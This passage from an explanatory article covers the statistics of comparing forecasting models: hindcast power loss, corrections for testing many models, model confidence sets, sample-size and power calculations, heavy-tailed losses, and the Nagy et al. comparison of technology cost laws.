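For the line and the quadratic, the full-sample alternative is an ordinary t-test on c. In the cost example, the t-statistic is −0.45. The test uses all six observations, while the hindcast produced only two forecasts.

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show how much evidence a hindcast can lose. They study expanding windows and use the Wald statistic, which for a single parameter is the square of its t-statistic. In large samples, if the noise has constant variance and the forecasts are one step ahead, the sum of the loss differentials divided by the noise variance is approximately

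W(full sample) − W(first calibration sample) + ln(ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the record in the first calibration sample, and the flexible model has one extra parameter. Suppose the extra parameter has a t-statistic of 2 in the full record and 1.4 in the first half. The hindcast statistic is then about 4 − 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. The subtraction discards the evidence from the first half. Starting the forecasts three quarters of the way through the record instead of one quarter costs as much power as throwing away 42% of the sample. (The formula assumes that the predictors vary in a stable way, so it does not apply directly to time trends.)

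This is a strong argument against using a hindcast to test whether a parameter is zero. But a forecaster may want to know how accurate the fitted models are with estimation error included. Hansen and Timmermann accept this as a reason for out-of-sample comparisons. Hindcasts can also show periods when a method stopped working, which a single full-sample statistic may hide.

Their other defence concerns searches through many models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, a published reply to Diebold, simulated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of useless predictors. They set a threshold that a single model with a fixed number of predictors would pass in-sample 5% of the time. When they tried every such model from a pool of 25 predictors, the chance that at least one passed in-sample rose above 70%. Out-of-sample, estimation error made these models forecast worse, so with four predictors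 per model, a researcher had to try all 4,845 combinations from a pool of 20 to have a 5% chance of a false success.

Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark–West adjustment weakens that protection because it corrects for the estimation error that normally puts large models at a disadvantage. A researcher who has tried many flexible models and reports only an adjusted test therefore has a weaker case than one whose flexible model also has a lower unadjusted error than the simple model. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, since a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious if the same model fits poorly in-sample.

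## How are many models, or many series, tested at once?

A 5% test limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a single comparison, but not in a search through many models. If a researcher tests twenty models that are only as accurate as the benchmark, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one model looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares searching over many models to a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise the next week and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 10,240 names, ten people will receive ten correct predictions in a row.

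### Bonferroni and Holm

With twenty models, the Bonferroni correction rejects each null hypothesis only if its p-value is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of one or more false rejections, at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and relaxes the threshold after each rejection. Suppose five models have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01 for every model, so only the first passes. Holm's threshold is also 0.01 for the first model, but it rises to 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for the second and 0.05/3 = 0.0167 for the third. The first two pass, and the procedure stops at the third. Both methods identify which models beat the benchmark.

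With few forecasts, that list will often be empty. In a one-sided sign test on ten forecasts, nine wins give a p-value of 0.011 and ten wins give 0.001. A model must therefore win all ten times to pass if the researcher tried twenty models, and even that is not enough if the researcher tried 52 or more.

Both corrections are also stricter than necessary when the models are similar. Twenty variants of a trend curve make nearly the same forecasts, so testing them all gives fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky result. If the test statistics are normal and independent, the largest of twenty exceeds 2.80 in 5% of searches. If each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the 5% cut-off is only about 2.2. The Bonferroni cut-off is 2.81 in both cases.

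### The reality check and superior predictive ability

White's reality check estimates the right cut-off from the data. Its null hypothesis is that even the best of the models is no more accurate than the benchmark. The test has four steps:

1. For each model, subtract its loss from the benchmark's loss for every outcome, average the P differences and multiply by √P. The largest result is the test statistic.
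2. Draw a new sample of P dates in blocks of random length, using the same dates for every model. The blocks preserve correlation over time, and the shared dates preserve correlation between models.
3. For each model, take its average over the resampled dates, subtract its original average and multiply by √P. Keep the largest result. The subtraction imposes the null hypothesis by making every model as accurate as the benchmark on average.
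4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a value at least as large as the test statistic.

The researcher need not refit the models for each resample, but must include every model tried, even those discarded early. White notes that accounting for other people's model searches would require their results too.

The reality check returns one p-value, for the best model. It can miss a good model if the researcher includes many bad ones. Step 3 treats even a very poor model as if it were as accurate as the benchmark, so if that model's errors are volatile, it may produce many of the largest resampled values and raise the p-value.

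Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each average by its standard error, which stops volatile models from dominating. It also leaves clearly inferior models below the benchmark in the resampling. With P forecasts, a model is clearly inferior if its t-statistic is at or below −√(2 ln ln P), which is −1.29 for ten forecasts and −1.62 for 40. The test still returns a single p-value for the whole group.

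Both tests rely on large samples. If we resample the ten differentials from the hand calculation (4, 1, −2 and so on) one date at a time, the resampled averages have a variance of 6/10, the same underestimate that made the original Diebold–Mariano test reject too easily. Including poor models in the search makes the reality check reject too rarely, but the two errors may not cancel. With ten one-step forecasts, Holm's method applied to exact tests is safer, though it has little power.

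### The model confidence set

Sometimes no model is a natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, start with all the candidates and test whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equality, they drop the worst model and test the rest, and they repeat this until the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form the confidence set.

The version they recommend uses the largest absolute t-statistic between any two models as its test statistic and sets the cut-off with a bootstrap. The worse model in that pair drops out. A second version compares each model with the group's average. *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* (2014) reports that a programming error affected the original results for this second version, and that a corrected version is conservative and keeps relatively many models.

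The procedure also gives each model a p-value, which is the highest from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an example from the 2011 paper, the first five tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07. The third model's p-value is therefore 0.04, although its own test gave 0.02. The first four models are removed at the 5% level, but only the first is removed at the 3% level, because the second test's p-value is above 0.03 and the procedure stops there.

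Stopping at the first failure to reject prevents false positives from accumulating over the sequence of tests. In large samples, a 95% set contains all the best models at least 95% of the time. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) notes that if exactly one model is best, the chance of including it approaches 100% as the sample grows. Neither guarantee covers small samples, and a model's inclusion in the set is not evidence that it is as good as the others.

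With few forecasts, the model confidence set often keeps every model. If ten equally accurate models have independent losses with the same variance, the largest of their 45 pairwise t-statistics exceeds 3.16 in 5% of large samples. If the true gap between two models is two standard errors, a test of that pair alone would detect it about half the time, but the pair's t-statistic would exceed 3.16 only 12% of the time. Hansen and colleagues consider it a strength that the set stays large when the data contain little information.

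A small evaluation sample can still leave few methods in the confidence set. *A robust functional time series forecasting method* (Shang, 2019) compared four methods on 33 one-day-ahead forecasts of hourly ozone levels in Sacramento. At 80% confidence, only one method remained under either version of the test. Its mean squared error was 28% below the standard method's but only 2% below the runner-up's. The methods were closely related, and small gaps are easier to detect when losses are strongly correlated. But the bootstrap was based on only 33 days, so the runner-up's elimination is weak evidence that it was worse.

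Hansen and colleagues advise caution when forecasts come from fitted models, and say that nested models require a different test here too.

A forecaster who recalculates the model confidence set every year risks dropping the best model by mistake each time. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, developed sets that limit the probability of making this mistake at any date, without requiring a large sample.

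Averaging accuracy over all dates may also hide differences between models. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) simulated ten models whose differences in accuracy reversed between two states of the economy. Building a separate confidence set for each state eliminated many of the models, and it eliminated more as the sample grew.

### Pooling many short series

A sign test cannot find a significant difference between two models on a series with five or fewer forecasts, but a forecaster with a dozen such series can test whether one model tends to be more accurate across them.

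Suppose one of two models has the lower average loss on 9 of 12 series. If both models were equally likely to win each series, the chance of nine or more wins would be (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in favor of the other model gives p = 0.146. Ten wins would give p = 0.039. The same 75% win rate on 24 series would give p = 0.023, so testing more series can provide evidence that no single series provides.

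The count has to use the right unit of replication, meaning the item that counts as one independent trial. Suppose each series has four forecasts, and the model wins all four on nine series and loses all four on the other three. Counting forecasts gives 36 wins out of 48 and a p-value of 0.0007. But forecasts for one series are not independent, so the four wins may be little more than one result repeated. For a claim about other series of the same kind, the unit is the series and the p-value is 0.146. (A mixed-effects error model, which researchers have used for technology costs, is another way to allow for what forecasts of one technology have in common.)

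Even whole series may not be independent. A recession or a jump in energy prices can affect many costs in the same year, and a model that predicts steep declines will then do badly on all of them. If the loss differentials of every two series have a correlation of r, the average over N series is only as reliable as an average over

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent ones. With 12 series and a correlation of 0.2, this is 3.75. However many series the forecaster adds, it stays below 1/r, which is 5.

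This dependence can make a sign test reject far too often. A test that rejects when either model has ten or more wins has a size of 3.9% if the twelve differentials are independent, but 21% if they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2.

One remedy is to average the differentials across series at each date and test the averages. This allows for shared shocks, but each date then counts as one observation, so twelve series with the same four dates provide only four observations. Adding series from other periods would help more than adding series from the same years.

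### Rank tests for several models

When more than two models compete across many series, as in forecasting competitions, analysts often compare ranks. They rank the k models on each of N series, with 1 for the lowest error, and calculate each model's average rank R. If the models are equally good, every average should be close to (k + 1)/2. The Friedman test measures how far the averages are from that value:

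Q = 12N/[k(k + 1)] × sum of [R − (k + 1)/2]²

In large samples, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if the models are equally good.

Suppose three models have average ranks of 1.42, 2.00 and 2.58 on 12 series. Then Q is 8.2 and the p-value is 0.017, so the models differ. To find out which ones, the Nemenyi test uses a critical difference:

q × √[k(k + 1)/(6N)]

At the 5% level, q is 2.34 for three models, so the average ranks of two models must differ by at least 0.96 for the difference to be significant. The first and third models differ by 1.17, which is significant, but the second is not significantly different from either.

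With ten models, q rises to 3.16 and the critical difference on 12 series is 3.9 ranks. On 1,000 series it would be 0.43, so the tests can detect very small differences in a large competition. But both tests assume independent series, and shared shocks can make these small differences look more certain than they are.

Ranks let an analyst combine series with different units, and they limit the influence of a single huge error. But they don't show how much more accurate one model was than another. The gap between two models' average ranks also depends on which other models are included, because a third model widens the gap between their ranks on a series only when its error falls between theirs.

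The chi-squared approximation can also be poor when there are few series. With two models, the Friedman test is a large-sample version of the sign test. If one model wins on nine of 12 series, the Friedman test gives a p-value of 0.083, whereas the exact sign test gives 0.146.

### Bootstrap win rates

A bootstrap win rate measures how often one model beats another when the data change slightly. The analyst draws many samples from the data with replacement and compares the models on each one. Each model's win rate is the share of samples on which it wins.

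The meaning of the win rate depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling the calibration data and refitting the models shows whether the ranking depends on a few calibration observations. Resampling the series shows how much the result might change with other series of the same kind. In the example with nine wins out of 12, resampling the series gives a 95% interval of 50% to 100% for the share of wins.

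*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compares six formulas that predict an AI model's error from its size and training data. Bryant and Liu tested their own formula, which has eight free parameters, against five others, including the well-known five-parameter Chinchilla formula. On each of nine data sets, they held out the training runs with the most computation in one test and those with the most data in another, which gave 18 comparisons. In each comparison, they refitted the formulas to 200 resamples of the remaining runs and predicted the same held-out runs. Their formula had the lowest median prediction error in 16 comparisons, and in each of these it beat the best competitor in most resamples.

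They then applied a sign test to the 200 winners and reported p-values below 0.001 in all 16 cases. But the resamples are not independent trials, because they all reuse the same data. In one comparison the win rate was 62%, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009 with 200 resamples. The same rate would give 0.12 with 50 resamples and less than 10⁻²⁵ with 2,000, although the evidence would be no different. The win rates are more informative, and against the best competitor they reached 95% in only three of the 16 cases.

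A test that counts data sets is more credible. The new formula had the lowest median error in both comparisons on seven of the nine data sets, and in one comparison on each of the other two. A sign test that leaves out the two split results gives a p-value of 0.016. This is fairly good evidence for the flexible formula, though five of the nine data sets come from similar studies of language models and may not be fully independent.

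## How many forecasts does it take to detect a real difference?

A test can fail to detect a difference between two models because they are equally accurate or because there are too few forecasts. To tell which is plausible, a forecaster needs to know how many forecasts the test would need to detect a difference large enough to matter. That number depends on the size of the difference and on how much the loss differentials vary.

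### The sample-size formula

Let Δ be the true mean of the loss differential and ω² its long-run variance. The average of P differentials then has a standard error of ω/√P. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so 80% power requires Δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for P gives

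P = 7.85 ω²/Δ²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The formula treats ω as known and the average as normally distributed, so it is only a rough guide when P is small.

For squared-error loss, suppose that both models are unbiased and have normal errors, with variances v₁ and v₂ and a correlation of r. The errors are independent from one forecast to the next. A squared normal error has variance 2v², and the covariance between the two models' squared errors is 2r²v₁v₂. The variance of the differential is therefore

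ω² = 2v₁² + 2v₂² − 4r²v₁v₂

If the second model's mean squared error is 20% lower, we can set v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.8. Then Δ is 0.2 and ω² is 3.28 − 3.2r². The test needs about 135 forecasts if the correlation r is 0.9 (ω² = 0.688) and about 490 if it is 0.5 (ω² = 2.48). The next table gives the number of forecasts needed for other gaps in mean squared error.

| Reduction in mean squared error | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
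|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,130 | 550 | 72 |
| 20% | 490 | 135 | 28 |
| 30% | 200 | 62 | 21 |
| 50% | 63 | 28 | 17 |

A high correlation helps because shocks that affect both forecasts cancel in the differential. But under these assumptions ω² is never less than 2Δ², so the formula always gives a minimum of at least 16 forecasts, even if one model is perfect. A sign test would need fewer in that case, since six wins out of six are enough to reject at the 5% level.

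When a line and a quadratic are fitted to the same six annual observations and the true path is straight, the quadratic's expected squared error one step ahead is more than twice the line's. The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.67. Detecting even this large gap with 80% power takes about 41 independent forecasts. A test with ten forecasts would detect it less than 30% of the time.

### Ashley's estimates

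Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated a million pairs of error series with equal variances to find how large an observed gap in accuracy must be to count as significant. The threshold was the ratio of mean squared errors that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. For errors without serial correlation, a 20% reduction in mean squared error (a ratio of 1.25) reaches this threshold at about 45 forecasts if the two models' errors correlate at 0.9, and at about 160 if they correlate at 0.5.

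These numbers are about a third of those from the formula because Ashley's cut-off is one-sided, and a model whose true advantage equals the cut-off will pass only about half the time. To match these conditions, we can replace 7.85 in the formula with 1.645², or 2.71. The formula then gives 46 and 168 forecasts, close to the results of Ashley's simulations.

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. This requirement is slightly too strict, because Ashley counts a ratio of 1.20 as a 20% reduction when it is a 17% reduction. Even so, a planned comparison needs a larger sample than one in which a 20% gap just reaches significance, because a sample of that size will miss a true 20% gap about half the time.

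Serial correlation raises the number of forecasts needed. If each model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next, and the two models' errors correlate at 0.9, a 20% reduction becomes significant at about 70 forecasts instead of 45. With a serial correlation of 0.9, the critical ratio is still 1.40 after 160 forecasts.

One of Ashley's examples uses 96 quarterly forecasts of growth in the Dow Jones stock index from 1975 to 1998. A time-series model had a mean squared error 16% below that of a no-change forecast (Diebold–Mariano p = 0.06) and 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast (p = 0.22). The models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, so if the 8% advantage were real, a test would need about 1,400 quarters to detect it with 80% power. With the 96 quarters available, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting it.

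### Power in simulations

Shin and Schor measured power in the simulations they used to study false rejections. They set each test's cut-off so that it rejected exactly 5% of the time when the models were equally accurate. This size correction prevents a test from appearing powerful just because it rejects too readily. They then made the flexible model less accurate than the forecast of zero by shortening its window to 25 observations. For one-step forecasts, the resulting gap in mean squared error was only about 3%.

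| Version | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 12 | P = 1,000, h = 1 | P = 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 6.6% | 75% | 61% |
| Fixed-b | 12.7% | 6.8% | 81% | 63% |
| Cosine | 12.1% | 6.2% | 81% | 63% |
| Two blocks | 8.5% | 5.4% | 19% | 13% |
| Ten blocks | 11.9% | 7.0% | 71% | 49% |

With 75 forecasts, every version of the test detects the difference only slightly more often than it would falsely reject if there were none. With 1,000 forecasts, the versions that do not use blocks detect it 61% to 81% of the time. The fixed-smoothing tests have at least as much power as the original in nearly every column, so they lose little power here by protecting against false rejections. The exception is the two-block test, which has low power even with 1,000 forecasts because it estimates the variance from just two averages.

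A better test cannot make up for a small sample when the difference in accuracy is this small. With annual data, the only practical remedies are to look for larger differences or to pool series whose shocks are largely unrelated.

### When one model stays ahead for years

Loss differentials can be strongly dependent, with one model ahead for a long stretch and then behind for another. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2021) simulated differentials in which each deviation from the mean was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock with variance 1. The true mean was either 0 (equal accuracy) or 1. The next table shows how often a periodogram test with three cycles, run at the 5% level, rejected equal accuracy after 50 forecasts.

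| ρ | Equal accuracy | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 73% | 73% |

As ρ rises, the test first loses power and then starts to reject whether or not there is a difference, so a rejection at ρ = 0.99 is no evidence of a difference. The test loses power because the long-run variance of these differentials is 1/(1 − ρ)², which grows with ρ. By the sample-size formula, 80% power requires 31 forecasts when ρ is 0.5, 126 when it is 0.75 and 785 when it is 0.9.

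Doubling the evaluation sample to 100 forecasts hardly helps when ρ is 0.9. With the number of cycles raised to four, the test rejected equal accuracy 18% of the time when the models were equally accurate and 37% of the time when they were not. Using a single cycle on 50 forecasts reduced false rejections to 9% but also reduced the detection rate to 14%.

As with the unemployment estimates, a naive benchmark is often the cause. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant prediction of 2%. The constant prediction's errors were highly persistent because inflation can stay above or below 2% for years. The model was more accurate at short horizons, but the test failed to reject equal accuracy. So a naive benchmark can be hard to beat at a conventional significance level even when its forecasts are poor.

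### Heavy-tailed losses

A few extreme losses can also determine the result of a comparison. In another of Ashley's examples, two models of US wheat consumption each made 16 quarterly forecasts. One model's mean squared error was 19% lower than the other's, and a bootstrap test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.03. The p-values could be this low with only 16 forecasts because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made one very large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction fell to 15% and the median p-value rose to 0.08.

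The sample-size formula does not apply when the differential has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The tail index measures how quickly extreme values become rare. If the index is k, the chance of a value larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/xᵏ, and the variance is infinite when k is below 2. Squaring an error halves its tail index. Errors with an index of 3, a figure often given for stock returns, have a finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and therefore an infinite variance.

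In *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) simulated such differentials with a true mean of zero. When the extremes were equally likely to favour either model, a 5% Diebold–Mariano test rejected between 3% and 8% of the time. When 90% of the extremes favoured the same model, it rejected about 17% of the time at an index of 1.5 and about 71% at an index of 1.1. These rates were nearly the same with 1,000 forecasts as with 100,000.

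The skewed case is so bad because the average is zero only when the rare, enormous values are included, and most samples contain too few of them. The sample average then falls on the opposite side of zero from those values, and the estimated variance is too small to reflect the error.

Frederiksen and colleagues propose subsampling, which estimates the critical values by recalculating the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the record. At an index of 1.5, subsampling reduced the false rejection rate to 8% with 1,000 forecasts and 6% with 5,000. At an index of 1.1, the rate was still 50% with 1,000 forecasts. The 70% rate in the paper's abstract is therefore a worst case, but subsampling does not work well in that case.

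Subsampling changed the result of a comparison on real data. Ten models forecast the daily loss that the Korean won-dollar exchange rate should exceed only 5% of the time. Over 6,333 days, the standard test found one volatility model significantly better than the other nine. The subsampling test did not find it significantly better than three of them, which used a rolling window of past returns. The differences in forecast loss had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and most of the extreme values favored the volatility model.

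Ten or twenty outcomes are too few to estimate the tail index, so a forecaster has to rely on knowledge of similar series. A useful check is whether the conclusion holds without the largest differential. Using log errors also limits the influence of forecasts that are off by a large factor.

### Rare events

Forecasts of rare events contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose two forecasters issue 99% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome 99% of the time. The usual score for an interval is its width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside. If an outcome falls inside both intervals, the scores differ only by the difference in width, which was known beforehand. Only an outcome outside at least one of the intervals shows whether the narrower one was too narrow.

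Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the number of misses is the effective sample size, so a comparison of 99% intervals over 10,000 outcomes has an effective sample of little more than 100. In simulations with miss rates from 20% down to 0.5%, separating two forecasters took more outcomes as misses became rarer, but the number of misses needed hardly changed. The median number of misses needed was between 126 and 237, depending on the miss rate and on whether the worse interval was too narrow or too wide. These figures are for a method that lets the forecaster check the result after every outcome. A test with a sample size fixed in advance and a known variance needs about 40% to 60% as many.

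When few outcomes fall outside the forecast intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test favours the narrower interval. The narrower interval scores slightly better in most periods, and the variance estimate is small because the sample contains few of the large penalties for misses. A two-sided 5% test should wrongly favour each forecaster 2.5% of the time. With 250 forecasts of 99% intervals, Coelho found that the test wrongly favoured the narrower interval 12% of the time when outcomes were normal and 19% when they had fat tails and changing volatility. The rate was above 5% in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses.

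The usual small-sample corrections changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they correct the variance estimate, not the skewness of the differentials. A bootstrap of the test statistic did much better, with rates of 3.6% or less in all but one case.

Coelho found signs of the same bias when testing forecasts of the worst 2.5% of daily returns on seven stock indices over 250-day windows. Tests that significantly favoured the less cautious model disagreed with the ranking on the remaining days 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for tests that significantly favoured the more cautious model.

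Ten annual forecasts with well-calibrated 90% intervals produce about one miss, which gives almost no evidence about whether narrower intervals would be better. Point forecasts make fuller use of the ten outcomes because every error affects the score.

### A non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

Even several years of daily forecasts may leave a comparison undecided. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested neural networks on the closing level of the S&P 500. For each of two network types, they averaged the forecasts of ten networks and compared the result with a naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast had the lowest typical error, at 53.2 index points against 53.7 and 53.9 for the network averages. The p-values for these differences were 0.25 and 0.18.

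Sitaula and Opitz note that this does not show the networks to be as accurate as the naive forecast, because the test lacked the power to settle the matter. If the observed gaps were the true ones, 80% power would take about 5,700 days for one type of network and 4,200 for the other, or roughly 23 and 17 years of trading. (The observed gaps are themselves noisy, so these are illustrations and not estimates.)

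A confidence interval is more informative here than "not rejected". For the network with the p-value of 0.18, the 95% interval for the difference in mean squared error runs from 1.3% below the naive forecast to 6.9% above it. The data are compatible with equal accuracy and with a clear loss, but any gain is probably too small to be useful. That is a fairly good answer for someone deciding whether to build the network, even though the test was inconclusive.

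To show that two models are practically equal, a forecaster has to choose a margin and show that the whole plausible range for the difference in their accuracy lies inside it. The standard procedure tests the difference against each end of the margin at the 5% level. It needs about 160 forecasts for 80% power if the margin is 20% of the mean squared error, the models are truly equal, and their errors correlate at 0.9. That is more than the 135 needed to detect a 20% difference.

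### Should the better track record decide?

Kunst observes that it has become customary, and is often required, to add a significance test to a forecast comparison, and that this may have led people to doubt a ranking whenever the difference is not significant. Costantini and Kunst suspect that the "simplicity booster", which keeps the simple model unless the flexible one is significantly better, is too conservative.

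Requiring a significant difference before choosing the flexible model often means rejecting it when it is better. Suppose that one of two models has a mean squared error 20% below the other's, their errors correlate at 0.9, and there are ten forecasts. Under the normal approximation, the better model has the better track record about 78% of the time. If the flexible model is better, following the track record therefore selects it that often, while requiring 5% significance selects it only 12% of the time. If the simple model is better, following the track record wrongly selects the flexible model 22% of the time, and requiring significance almost never does.

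In this example, the significance rule makes fewer mistakes only if the flexible model had less than about a one in four chance of being the better model before anyone saw the forecasts. With 40 forecasts, that threshold falls to about one in ten, because the track record is more reliable.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) noted that a hindcast already puts the larger model at a disadvantage. Costantini and Kunst cite two results on how strong this penalty is in large samples. If the scored share of the record stays fixed as the record grows, choosing the model with the lower hindcast error works much like using AIC. If that share approaches 100%, this method eventually selects the true model, provided it is among the candidates. Adding a significance test in either case penalizes complexity a second time.

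In their own simulations, as in Kolassa's, the correct model was sometimes not the most accurate. They generated series in which each value depended on the previous value and the previous random shock. Over a sizable range of settings, a model that ignored the previous shock forecast better than one with the correct form. That range was smaller with 100 observations than with 50. This result is a reason to compare expected errors, but not to demand 5% significance.

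In the six-point cost example, the forecaster used the quadratic only if the estimated bend was significant at the 16% level. The table shows the expected squared error of the year-nine forecast, in units of s², under this rule and under a 5% test.

| True bend, in standard errors | 16% level | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 28 |
| 2 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 28 | 42 |

The stricter test helps if there is no bend and hurts if the bend is large, so it suits someone who has seen many similar costs fall along straight lines on a log scale. Someone without that knowledge has no particular reason to prefer it.

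A stricter standard can still make sense when the flexible model was the best of many tried, or when switching models is expensive, in which case the forecaster should compare the cost of switching with the expected gain in accuracy.

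## Which formula best predicted the cost of technologies?

Cost records for a technology are usually short, with one value a year for perhaps 15 years. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 such records to compare six formulas, four with two parameters and two with three. They made hindcasts, pooled the errors across technologies and tested whether the differences between formulas were larger than chance would explain. Both three-parameter formulas did badly, though it is less certain why.

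### The six formulas

Let y be the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, q the number of units produced that year, and x the total produced up to and including that year. Each formula predicts the logarithm of y.

| Law | Formula for log y | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | b + at | 2 |
| Wright | b + a log x | 2 |
| Lagged Wright | b + a log(x − q) | 2 |
| Goddard | b + a log q | 2 |
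| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | b + a log q + c log(x − q) | 3 |
| Nordhaus | b + at + c log x | 3 |

Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the exponent a is −0.38, for example, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, a fall of 23%. The usual explanation is that producers learn from experience. Under Moore's law, a generalization of Gordon Moore's prediction about transistors, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much producers make. Goddard's law attributes progress to economies of scale, so the cost depends only on the current year's output. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined economies of scale with learning, and Nordhaus combined learning with the passage of time.

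The three-parameter formulas contain simpler ones as special cases. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula becomes the lagged Wright law when a is zero and Goddard's formula when c is zero. Nordhaus's formula likewise becomes Moore's or Wright's when one of its coefficients is zero.

### From 62 records to 37,745 errors

Each record had to include cost and production for at least ten consecutive years, and the longest covered 39 years. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find that met this condition, including those for chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer.

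The hindcasts used an expanding window. At each origin, each formula was fitted by least squares and used to forecast every later year in the record. Moore's law needs only the date, but the other formulas also need production figures for the forecast year. The hindcasts used the actual figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by its base-10 log error, so a forecast that is off by a factor of three has an absolute error of about 0.5. They had already dropped Nordhaus's formula, and the remaining five produced 7,549 errors each, or 37,745 in total. Errors for the same technology are not independent, and a technology with a long record contributes many more errors than one with a short record.

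Errors also grow with the horizon. Nagy and colleagues tried a family of power transformations and found that the square root of the absolute log error was the best described by a straight line:

expected root error = (α + α′) + (β + β′)h

Here α and β are the formula's intercept and slope, α′ and β′ adjust them for the technology, and h is the horizon in years. A formula with a high α forecasts badly from the first year, and a high β means that its forecasts get worse quickly as the horizon lengthens.

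### Sixteen parameters instead of 620

Fitting this line separately to every combination of five formulas and 62 technologies would require 310 intercepts and 310 slopes. Some technologies have barely ten years of data, so many of these lines would mostly fit noise.

Nagy and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects model with 16 parameters. Each formula has its own α and β, which accounts for ten of them. The model treats each technology's pair of adjustments, α′ and β′, as a random draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero. This takes three parameters (the variance of α′, the variance of β′ and their covariance) instead of the 124 needed to estimate every adjustment freely. The last three parameters describe the scatter around the lines, including how fast the correlation between two errors fades as their forecast origins and target years move apart.

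The adjustments α′ and β′ also make the formulas easier to compare. A technology with erratic costs is hard to forecast with any formula, and the adjustments account for this difficulty separately from the differences between formulas.

The model makes two questionable assumptions. Once it has allowed for the technology, it treats the errors of different formulas as independent, even when they concern the same outcome. Those errors have much in common, so the test has less power than one that cancels the shared shocks. The model also has no term for a formula that suits some technologies better than others. If some formulas do, its p-values may be too low, because the 62 technologies then provide less evidence about the average difference than the model implies. It is hard to say which problem matters more. A sign test on the technologies would avoid both assumptions, and would reject equal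 accuracy at the 5% level if one formula had the lower average loss on at least 40 of the 62. It would still treat the technologies as independent, which is doubtful for the many chemicals that share raw materials and cover the same decades.

### What the hindcasts showed

Nordhaus's formula fitted the calibration samples well but gave large and inconsistent errors out of sample. Nagy and colleagues called this a sign of overfitting and left the formula out of the error model, so there is no significance test for it.

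The other five performed similarly. Their intercepts lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and their slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.026, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

At the 5% level, Goddard's law had a significantly higher intercept than every other formula, so its forecasts were worse at short horizons. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen had a significantly higher slope than Wright's law, the lagged Wright law and Goddard's law, so its forecasts were worse at long horizons. Moore's law also had a higher slope than Wright's law, but the significance of that difference was borderline.

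That last result is weak evidence for Wright's law. The five formulas form ten pairs, and comparing both the intercept and the slope for each pair takes 20 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. Wright's law also had an advantage because its forecasts used actual future production.

The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. With an intercept of 0.17, the typical error after twenty years ranges from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 3.4 across the slopes for the five formulas, and from 1.3 to almost 10 across the slopes for the technologies. A technology's own history is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a cost forecast than the choice of formula. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to predict.

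### Why Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to tell apart

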